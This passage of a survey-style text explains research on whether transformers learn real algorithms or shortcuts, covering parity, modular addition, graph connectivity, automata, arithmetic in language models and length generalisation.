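Furman and colleagues found a different obstacle in tree tensor networks, a simpler kind of model that can also represent parity. Among solutions with the smallest possible weights, these networks have no bad local minima for training to get stuck in, but they do have saddle points, where the slope is zero even though the loss can still decrease. For parity on n bits, they proved that one such point has order at least n/2. Near it, the loss can fall only in proportion to roughly the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 40 bits, moving by 0.1 would lower the loss by something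 like 10⁻²⁰. If transformers behave similarly, the loss for parity is almost flat over a wide area and very steep close to the solution, and both make gradient descent harder.

### The globality barrier

Sensitivity applies to functions of bits, and the subset argument needs a large family of targets. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, wanted a measure that works for any single task. Their globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens a learner must look at to get some useful information about the answer, given that it already knows how often each token occurs. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

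I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ 1/poly(n).

X[S] denotes the tokens at those positions, P̂ is the count of each token in the whole input, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side means that this quantity can shrink no faster than polynomially as n grows.

The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a graph with 2n points, which form either one ring or two separate rings of n points each. The task is to determine whether two marked points lie on the same ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. This design also rules out the statistical shortcuts that random graphs allow.

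Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights on this task. The amount of training needed rose steeply with n. At n = 7, where the graph has 14 points, the smallest model had not learned the task after 100,000 steps of 512 fresh graphs each, or about 51 million graphs. By comparison, Merrill and Sabharwal's 32-layer construction can handle graphs with 128 points.

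Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows. They prove one direction for a variant of the cycle task with three rings, assuming random starting weights and gradients computed over the whole distribution. The rest is unproven, and they note that particular position encodings or one-way attention could make some tasks easier.

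The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with the work on sensitivity. The number of ones in a string determines its parity, so the parity of all the bits has a globality degree of zero, and under the conjecture it should be learnable at any fixed length. The two don't contradict each other, because Hahn and Rofin never proved that training must fail. But nobody has fully explained why small transformers, such as those Altabaa and colleagues trained, so often fail on parity.

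A longer computation doesn't remove the barrier on its own. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to show that transformers still fail when they write a trace before answering but receive no training signal about what to write. The extra tokens let the transformer represent the algorithm, but training must still find useful intermediate results from the final answer alone.

### What step supervision changes

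The barrier disappears if the training data include the right intermediate results. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 3, 4 and 6. A trace can give the parity of bits 1 and 3, then the parity of bits 4 and 6, then the parity of those two results. Each step combines only two earlier values. With 64 bits, the first step has 2,016 possible pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets of 32 bits, so the correct pair has a detectable effect on the gradient.

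*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that gradient descent can learn the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a polynomial number of updates if it trains on such a tree of partial results. The paper extends the proof to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, given suitable intermediate steps. Both results are for a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, rather than a transformer.

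Kim and Suzuki proved the parity result for a one-layer transformer, which learns the task in a single gradient update. The proof uses teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own, as language models normally do when training on text. At the start, attention is uniform. For each step, the gradient depends on how well the correct result matches the product of each pair of earlier values. The right pair matches on every example, while the matches and mismatches of a wrong pair nearly cancel. With slightly more than d² examples, the difference is clear enough for one large update to direct attention to the right pair at every step.

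The conditions are strict and quite different from standard training in the narrow sense. Attention depends only on position, training adjusts only the attention scores, and Kim and Suzuki chose a fixed feed-forward function that turns the average of two bits into their parity. They built in the two-bit operation, so the network only had to learn where to apply it.

Kim and Suzuki tested the same kind of network on 64-bit inputs, with 100,000 examples and lower learning rates. With 32 relevant bits, training on the final answer alone did no better than chance, even with more layers. With step supervision and teacher forcing, the network solved the task. With step supervision alone, it learned some of the early steps, but its mistakes carried over into later ones and it never predicted the final answer. It succeeded without teacher forcing only when they added a filter that blocked each level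 of the tree until the network had learned the level below.

Other proofs suggest that the intermediate steps in the training data matter more than the architecture. A linear next-token predictor scores each possible next token by a weighted sum over the preceding ones. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a dataset of step-by-step traces from which even a linear predictor can learn to approximate that function. In an experiment, a network with 775 million weights and no attention was trained on worked steps and multiplied four-digit numbers about as accurately as a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

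Malach also introduced length complexity, the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs. For parity, this number can be as low as about log n, but using fewer tokens requires a richer model, which needs more data or computation. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from final answers alone with learning from traces that also show the intermediate steps, when the same rule produces every token. Let T be the number of steps and D the rule class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied its rules are. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to D·T with answers alone, but grows at most in proportion to D·log T with traces. For a thousand steps, ignoring constants, T contributes a factor of 1,000 in the first case and about 10 in the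 second.

The trace matters more for computation than for data. A trace of T tokens splits into T separate next-token problems, so learning the whole process is no harder than learning one step. Without the trace, the learner has to search for a rule whose unseen intermediate results lead to the right answers. For data, Joshi and colleagues also show that the amount needed does not have to depend on T if the class contains finitely many rules. Any network with fixed-precision weights belongs to such a class.

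This search can provably be infeasible even for a very simple rule, which compares a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. An efficient method can learn the rule from traces, but no polynomial-time method can reliably get meaningfully above 50% accuracy from answers alone, under an assumption about circuits that follows from standard beliefs in cryptography.

Joshi and colleagues score only the final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) is stricter and counts any wrong token in the trace as a failure, which comes closer to testing whether the learner has acquired the algorithm. None of these proofs covers an ordinary multi-layer transformer in which all the weights are trained.

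### Multiplication from answers alone

The same contrast appears in multiplication, a task that nobody designed to be hard. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from random weights on 80,800 problems, each multiplying two four-digit numbers. The networks had two layers with four attention heads each, and all numbers were written with the lowest digit first.

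Bai and colleagues trained one network only on questions and answers. They trained another with implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes the written steps from the training data. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the worked solution, until only the question and the answer remained.

| Training | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| Answers only, 2 layers | About 1% |
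| Answers only, 12 layers | About 1% |
| Steps shown, then gradually removed, 2 layers | 100% |
| Answers plus a running-sum target, 2 layers | 99% |

The two-layer networks had the same architecture, and none of them wrote out any steps at test time. The successful runs therefore prove that weights for the task exist in a network of this size, even though training on answers alone didn't find them.

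Long multiplication illustrates the difficulty. The digit at place k, counting from 0 on the right, comes from adding all the digit products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the previous place. The last digit of that sum is the answer's digit, and the rest is the new carry. For 12 × 34, the first sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit numbers, the digit at place 0 depends on one product, while the digit at place 3 depends on ten.

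The network trained on answers quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and later the digit at place 2. It never learned the four digits in between. About 81% of its digits were correct, and this stayed the same after 60 passes through the data. By then almost all the error came from the middle digits, but gradient descent still did not find better weights.

Bai and colleagues then examined the network that had succeeded. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and its second layer fetched the pairs needed for each digit of the answer. They could also read the running sum from its internal values much more accurately than from those of the failed network. They therefore added a loss term that trained two attention heads to predict the running sum at each digit, and accuracy rose from about 1% to 99% with no written steps. This is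 another form of step supervision, because someone has to know to teach the running sum. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication.

The failure may also depend on how the model is trained. In earlier work, a model with 2 billion weights reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning on multiplication. That result has been described as a plateau, but it is far better than 1%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the problem as a single line of digits. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights is enough. That model has much of long multiplication built in, so it doesn't show that standard training works, but it does show how much the format of the data can matter.

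### No method learns every algorithm

Gaussian elimination solves the hidden-subset problem easily, so parity is hard only for certain methods. But if secure ciphers exist, no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and outputs alone. Anyone who has a cipher's secret key can quickly compute the first bit of a coded message. A learner that could predict that bit for new messages after seeing enough examples could partly break the cipher without the key, which is infeasible if the cipher is secure. Malach contrasts this long-established result with what traces make possible, as do Wies and colleagues.

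Such functions can be simple enough to compute without a trace. Joshi and colleagues assume that circuits in TC0, the class that limits a single forward pass, are hard to learn. This assumption follows from the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. Better optimisers or larger models would not remove this limit, because it applies to every efficient learner.

However, these are worst-case results, and they don't imply that addition or sorting is as hard to learn as a cipher. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent on a simplified one-layer transformer recovers rules such as "average the tokens at these fixed positions", given random Gaussian inputs. Each relevant token in such a rule is correlated with the answer on its own, whereas a single bit of a hidden parity is not. Since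 training can't find every algorithm, the useful question is which ones it finds, and from which data.

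## Does a trained transformer learn the algorithm or a shortcut?

Standard training sometimes produces a real algorithm. The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

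Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a modulus P, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P for some whole number k. It then combines the two inputs in line with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score

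cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

An example is 10 + 3 on the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, where each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is the point at 30°, so the answer is 1.

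The wrong answers 0 and 2 score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. Adding the scores from a second circle with k = 5, on which each hour is 150°, widens the gap. The right answer scores 1 on both circles, for a total of 2. The answers 0 and 2 total 0.87 − 0.87 = 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. With a modulus of 113, a single circle would separate the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answers by less than 0.002. The trained network used five circles.

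A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the network. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons (the units of the feed-forward network) with values from fitted trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. When they deleted everything except the five key frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher.

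Repeating the same measurements during training shows how the algorithm developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples. The trigonometric mechanism then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The sudden jump in accuracy came afterwards, as the memorised answers faded.

The likely cause is weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all the weights. Memorising and adding angles both fit the training pairs, but adding angles takes smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to adding angles. So on this small training set, low prediction error alone did not favour the algorithm over a memorised table. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

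### One task, several procedures

Other networks seem to add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed to be uniform. They called the rotation method the "Clock" and reported that the network with uniform attention used another method, which they called the "Pizza".

The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°. This is half of 30°, so doubling the angle gives the answer, 1. A feed-forward network can do the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for each candidate answer is then roughly

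|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, because this distance is then zero. On the twelve-hour clock, 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 0 and 2. The network avoids this failure by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles it was 91%.

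This weakness also helps show which algorithm a network uses, because only Pizza scores depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in the network with uniform attention and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula for about 75%. They then trained many networks with attention set at strengths between uniform and normal. As attention got stronger, the networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. However, only about a third of their one-layer transformers and about a tenth of their deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

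In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there are two methods. They found the pattern of midpoints in networks thought to use the Clock too, including one that Zhong and colleagues had released. Across hundreds of trained networks, the inputs to first-layer neurons were close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), with the same shift φ for both numbers. This is a sum of two waves, but the Clock needs products of waves at that stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

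*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares the networks at a more abstract level and argues that, at that level, they all approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a rule for recovering a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers. So whether two of these networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on the level of detail, as it does for the versions of Euclid's method. All these analyses find that many of the networks use waves of a few frequencies. They differ on how the network combines its two inputs, which is harder to establish because different procedures can produce very similar scores.

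Researchers can also miss an algorithm if they order the numbers in a way that hides it. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found that the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network turns multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by these exponents instead of by size reveals a few clear frequencies, as in addition.

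Modular addition is a favourable case because the network only needs to handle a finite set of inputs and trains on a good share of them. For most tasks, the training data cover a tiny fraction of the inputs the algorithm should handle, so more shortcuts can fit the data.

### Finding paths or counting links

On graph connectivity, a transformer can learn a shortcut even when it is able to represent the algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, where each pair of points had an 8% chance of being linked. The network received a table of the links and had to predict, for every pair of points, whether a path joined them. An answer counted as correct only if it was right for every pair.

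Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs but nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points each. It was also nearly zero on graphs made of two separate clusters of ten points each, with every point linked to all the others in its cluster. Adding layers didn't help, and neither did an extensive search over training settings.

The failure on chains proves that the network had not learned connectivity in general, but it doesn't explain why. Two layers may be too few. To check this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with no feed-forward networks, in which each layer appends its output to its input. Let A be the table of links, with a 1 in row i and column j if points i and j are linked or are the same point. The entry of A³ in row i and column j counts the ways to get from i to j in three moves, where staying put counts as a move, so it is positive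 exactly when j is at most three links from i.

One attention layer can compute A³, because attention multiplies its input by itself to get the scores, then multiplies the scores by the input again. With simple weights, this turns A into A + A³, apart from a scaling factor. A second layer cubes that result and reaches nine links, so L layers reach 3ᴸ links. A two-layer network of this kind can therefore handle the chain test, since a chain of ten points is nine links long.

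Ye and colleagues also proved that this range is exact, provided the weights are not negative and the graph is large enough. They measured each graph by its diameter, the greatest distance between any two points that a path connects. Whatever the weights, an L-layer network fails on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1. In experiments that allowed negative weights, two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine links apart and unreliable beyond that. The limit was 27 links for three-layer networks and nine for a standard two-layer transformer.

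The problem therefore lies in training. Ye and colleagues showed that if the network treats all points alike, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part passes information only along links and computes powers of A. The other sums over the whole graph, ignoring which points are linked, so it can measure only how many links each point has. This second part supports the simple rule that two points with many links are probably connected. The rule often works on random graphs, but it fails completely on two separate clusters where every point has nine links, because no path runs from one cluster to the other.

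The path-finding part and the link-counting rule both grow early in training, and the data then determine which one dominates. When two points are joined by a path of ten links, the path-finding part of a two-layer network can't detect the connection, so training can reduce the error on this pair only by strengthening the link-counting rule. Graphs in separate pieces weaken the rule, because it predicts connections that don't exist.

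In the loss function that Ye and colleagues analysed, the gradient for each pair's score is proportional to 1 − R/φ, where R is 1 if the points are connected and 0 if not, and φ is the network's predicted probability that they are. For a disconnected pair, 1 − R/φ is 1, which pushes the score down mildly. For a connected pair with a predicted probability of 1%, it is 1 − 100 = −99, which pushes the score up strongly. A few distant connected pairs can therefore outweigh many disconnected ones.

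This analysis suggests that training should leave out the graphs that the network can't solve by following paths. Ye and colleagues retrained the standard two-layer transformer using only random graphs with a diameter of nine or less. It then generalised to the two chains and did better on the two clusters. In the simplified network, the path-finding part came to make up nearly all of the weights.

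Training data can also be too easy. A one-layer network has a range of three links, but one trained only on graphs with a diameter of two or less handled distances of two and failed at three. Including a small share of pairs beyond the network's range in the training data did no harm, though.

The proofs about training depend on non-negative weights and on the symmetry between points, but the result for the standard transformer suggests that the explanation holds more widely, at least for graphs of this size. The remedy doesn't change the architecture or the training method, but it requires knowing the network's range in advance and measuring the diameter of every training graph, which takes a working algorithm for finding paths. The algorithm that the network learns still works only within the network's range.

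The networks also received an answer for every pair of points, including neighbours and near neighbours. Each of the ring graphs of Abbe and colleagues, described earlier, came with only one answer, about two distant points. This difference probably helps explain why training made so much more progress here.

### Parallel solutions to sequential tasks

A network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs when it has learned only part of a sound method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that may change state with each new symbol. The pairwise merging used for the cup problem can simulate any finite automaton on an input of n symbols with about log n layers.

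Liu and colleagues proved that for many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result that breaks an automaton down into simple components. If the automaton contains nothing as complex as the five-cup problem, it needs only counters that wrap round and overwritable memory cells. A transformer can simulate either kind of component with one layer, counting by averaging over all positions and reading a memory cell by attending to the most recent write.

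Suppose a lift serves three floors and ignores any command to go beyond the top or bottom. It starts on the first floor and receives the commands up, up, up and down. Adding up all the commands gives the third floor, which is wrong because the third "up" had no effect. Adding up only the moves since the lift was last at the top or bottom gives the right answer, because no command has been ignored since then. The lift was at the top after the third command and has gone down once since, so it is on the second floor. A transformer can find the last visit to either end with one attention step and add up the later moves with another. Liu and colleagues looked inside networks trained on a task of this kind and found attention heads that picked out the most recent visit to each end.

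Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a "shortcut", even if it is correct on every input. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is a rule that fails on some valid inputs. Their experiments suggest that training often finds solutions that are shortcuts in both senses.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one for permutations of five objects, some network reached more than 99% accuracy on new strings. These results come from the best of 20 runs, and training was very unstable. The training data also gave the correct state after every symbol, which amounts to step supervision. For parity, each string came with the parity of its first bit, its first two bits, and so on, so the network could learn from short cases before long ones. When the researchers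 hid most of these states in the five-object task, the transformers often failed, while a recurrent network still succeeded.

The networks trained on parity turned out to be brittle. A random string of 100 bits has about 50 ones, and nearly all such strings have between 35 and 65. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, accuracy dropped, and the errors came on counts that were rare in training. This is what one would expect if the networks use the counting method described earlier and have learned its last step only for familiar counts. Recurrent networks had no such trouble. Nor did transformers that wrote out each state and attended mainly to recent tokens. (The parallel solutions also failed on longer strings.)

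Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks contain the constructions in their proofs. Apart from some attention patterns, their evidence comes from the networks' behaviour. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar counts fits the counting explanation well, but other mechanisms could cause the same errors.

### Tracking rearrangements in a language model

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside networks for evidence of particular algorithms. They took language models already trained on ordinary text, mainly a 160-million-weight version of Pythia, and trained them further on the permutation task with three or five objects. The model read 100 rearrangements and had to predict the order of the objects after each.

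Before examining the network's internal values, Li and colleagues worked out what several possible algorithms would look like there. One of their two methods was a probe, a small model that estimates some quantity, such as the current order of the objects, from those values. If the network applies one rearrangement per layer, a probe at layer 5 should be able to recover the order after about 5 rearrangements. If the network merges rearrangements in pairs, the number combined doubles with each layer, so the same probe should be able to recover the order after about 2⁵ = 32.

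Li and colleagues' other method, activation patching, changes the computation itself. They altered the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the model's final answer. They then copied the internal values for the first few positions at one layer from the original run into the altered run, and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of positions they need to copy should roughly double with each layer if the model merges rearrangements in pairs, but grow by only one if it works step by step.

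Both methods pointed to merging in pairs, and Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. Some models used pairwise merging alone. Others first worked out whether the total rearrangement was even or odd, meaning whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce it. This is easy to compute because it depends only on how many of the individual rearrangements are odd, and it rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. These models then used a form of merging to choose among the rest.

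Models of the second type used a correct rule for part of the answer and a less reliable method for the rest, and they generally performed less well on longer sequences. When they failed, they often still got the even-or-odd part right. During training, they first learned to predict even or odd for the whole sequence, and only later the exact order.

Which method a model learned depended on small details, sometimes only on the order of the training examples. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned pure merging if they had trained on text first, and the even-or-odd method if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also control which method a model learned. Models that first trained to predict even or odd kept using the even-or-odd method afterwards. Randomly initialised models that first trained on artificial documents, in which certain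 symbols tended to occur together, always learned pure merging.

These results show that training on text can affect which algorithm a model learns later, but they don't show that language models track events in ordinary stories or programs this way. Li and colleagues also note that a network running one of these algorithms must show the expected patterns, but that the patterns don't prove a network is running the algorithm.

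### How language models add

It is harder to tell whether pretrained language models have learned an algorithm or a shortcut for arithmetic, because nobody chose their training data to teach a particular method. Researchers have to infer the method from tests, and each kind of test supports a different conclusion.

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
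| High accuracy on new inputs of the same kind | The network has not just memorised its examples | Whether its rule works elsewhere |
| High accuracy on a different kind of input | The rule survives that particular change | Whether it survives other changes, and what the rule is |
| A successful probe | The information is present in the network | Whether the network uses it |
| A successful intervention | The output depends on the values that the researcher changed | Whether a different algorithm would pass the same test |

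Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models add by a version of the Clock. They tested three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Without special training for the task, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three models represent a number a approximately as a vector built from nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because it combines a straight line with circles. The T = 10 circle encodes the last digit, and the T = 2 circle encodes whether the number is odd or even.

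To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's internal vector with one from the helix formula for the original number. This raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's own vector for the original number. A general-purpose statistical summary with the same number of components raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial formula by 3.1. Removing the helix from the model's internal values did about as much damage as removing those values entirely. This is strong evidence that GPT-J relies on the helix when it adds. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure.

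Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later ones turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the first two helices into the third. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities, which would make the method a Clock. The same step is in dispute even for one-layer networks trained only on modular addition, so the evidence for the helix is considerably better than the evidence for the Clock.

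Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, and argued that these models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules of thumb, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. Within them, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to answer correctly. The researchers then looked at which problems activated each neuron. In 226 − 68, for example, one active neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons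 respond to other patterns, and the right answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons each raise its score slightly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple pattern.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. Some neurons may make answers between 80 and 90 more likely, and others may do the same for answers that end in 5. Each rule is crude, but only 85 satisfies both. In the helix account, the circle with T = 10 supplies the last digit, while the straight line and the circle with T = 100 supply the approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the activations of the important neurons in GPT-J vary periodically with a, b and a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10 could count as a heuristic about last digits in one study and as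 part of the Clock in the other.

The disagreement is about whether the model uses a general procedure to produce the rough size and last digit for every pair of numbers, or many separate patterns that happen to cover most pairs. Matching neurons to patterns doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a general procedure would also need neurons that respond to particular ranges and digits. Finding the helix doesn't either, since separate rules could use the same representation. The models' errors provide some evidence. GPT-J got about one sum in five wrong, and all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested had more trouble with larger numbers. A procedure that rotated every number accurately would not show that pattern, although an imprecise version might.

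Both teams also ran their main interventions on problems the models had answered correctly, using numbers short enough to be single tokens. A model that receives 47 as one token has no separate digits to line up, so it can't simply apply the column method that children learn. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B, which receives each digit as a separate token, must use some additional procedure to combine the digits.

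## Does a learned algorithm keep working on longer inputs?

A model that reads numbers digit by digit needs a rule for combining the digits, and a rule that works for three digits may fail for thirty. Testing longer inputs can separate an algorithm from a shortcut without looking inside the network. The same weights can process any input that fits in the context window, so a real algorithm should keep working as inputs grow. The question is simplest for tasks that a network answers directly, without writing a long trace.

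### Why longer inputs cause errors

A learned algorithm can fail on longer inputs because they use positions that never came up in training. If each position has its own learned vector, training on inputs of up to 50 tokens leaves the vector for position 51 at its random starting value. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) removed this obstacle by filling the context window with several examples at a time and shifting them at random, so that training adjusted the vector for every position. On some tasks, including addition, their networks still failed on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

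Unfamiliar distances between tokens cause errors too. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, always within a window of 256. Accuracy fell at both longer and shorter delays, even though the positions themselves were familiar. Rotary encoding (RoPE), the standard choice in large language models, did worst. ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as distance grows, did better. Networks with no position encoding did best in most of the tests. They can still learn about order because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones.

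Longer inputs also dilute attention. Suppose the relevant token has an attention score 5 higher than every other token. Its share of the attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 75% among 50 tokens but only 23% among 500. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this in its theoretical model by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input's length, which the standard attention formula doesn't do.

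Finally, the network may learn a rule tied to absolute position, such as "the answer starts at token 21". When Zhou and colleagues trained networks to count using sequences of a single length, the networks didn't generalise at all. Training on mixed lengths helps, but some tasks seem to need arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Position vectors that support this arithmetic up to length 20 have no natural extension to length 50.

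### The RASP-L conjecture

To predict which tasks generalise, Zhou and colleagues defined RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language described earlier. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions. It has no loops, and its numbers stay within a small fixed range.

*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data.

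Copying shows that a small change in a task can matter a lot. If all the tokens are different, as in c, a, d, b, the network can search the input for the token it just wrote and output the one after it. After writing a, it finds a in the input and writes d. This takes a very short program. If the input is a, b, a, a, b, finding an a isn't enough, because a different token may follow each one. The network has to keep track of its exact place, which is difficult in RASP-L.

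The results of Zhou and colleagues fit the conjecture:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Longest training input | Test input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | 150 | Almost perfect |
| Copying different tokens | Yes | 40 | 50 | Perfect |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | 60 | About half correct |
| Copying strings of two symbols | No | Various | 50 | Failed |
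| Addition and parity | No | Various | 5 or more tokens longer | No better than chance |

Zhou and colleagues claimed only that these programs predict behaviour, not that the trained weights contain them. They also did not define RASP-L precisely enough for anyone to prove that a task has no program, so a "no" in the table could just mean that nobody had found one.

### A language for counting

C-RASP, which *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced, is precise enough for such proofs. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy some condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". This program determines whether a string has at least as many ones as zeros:

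```
ones(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1
zeros(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0
answer(i) = ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)
```

The answer for the whole string is the value at its last position. For 01101, the count of ones there is 3 and the count of zeros is 2, so the answer is yes. A transformer can run this program with the equal attention described earlier for majority, which gives each count divided by the length. Because both counts are divided by the same number, comparing the fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts, and the same weights work at every length.

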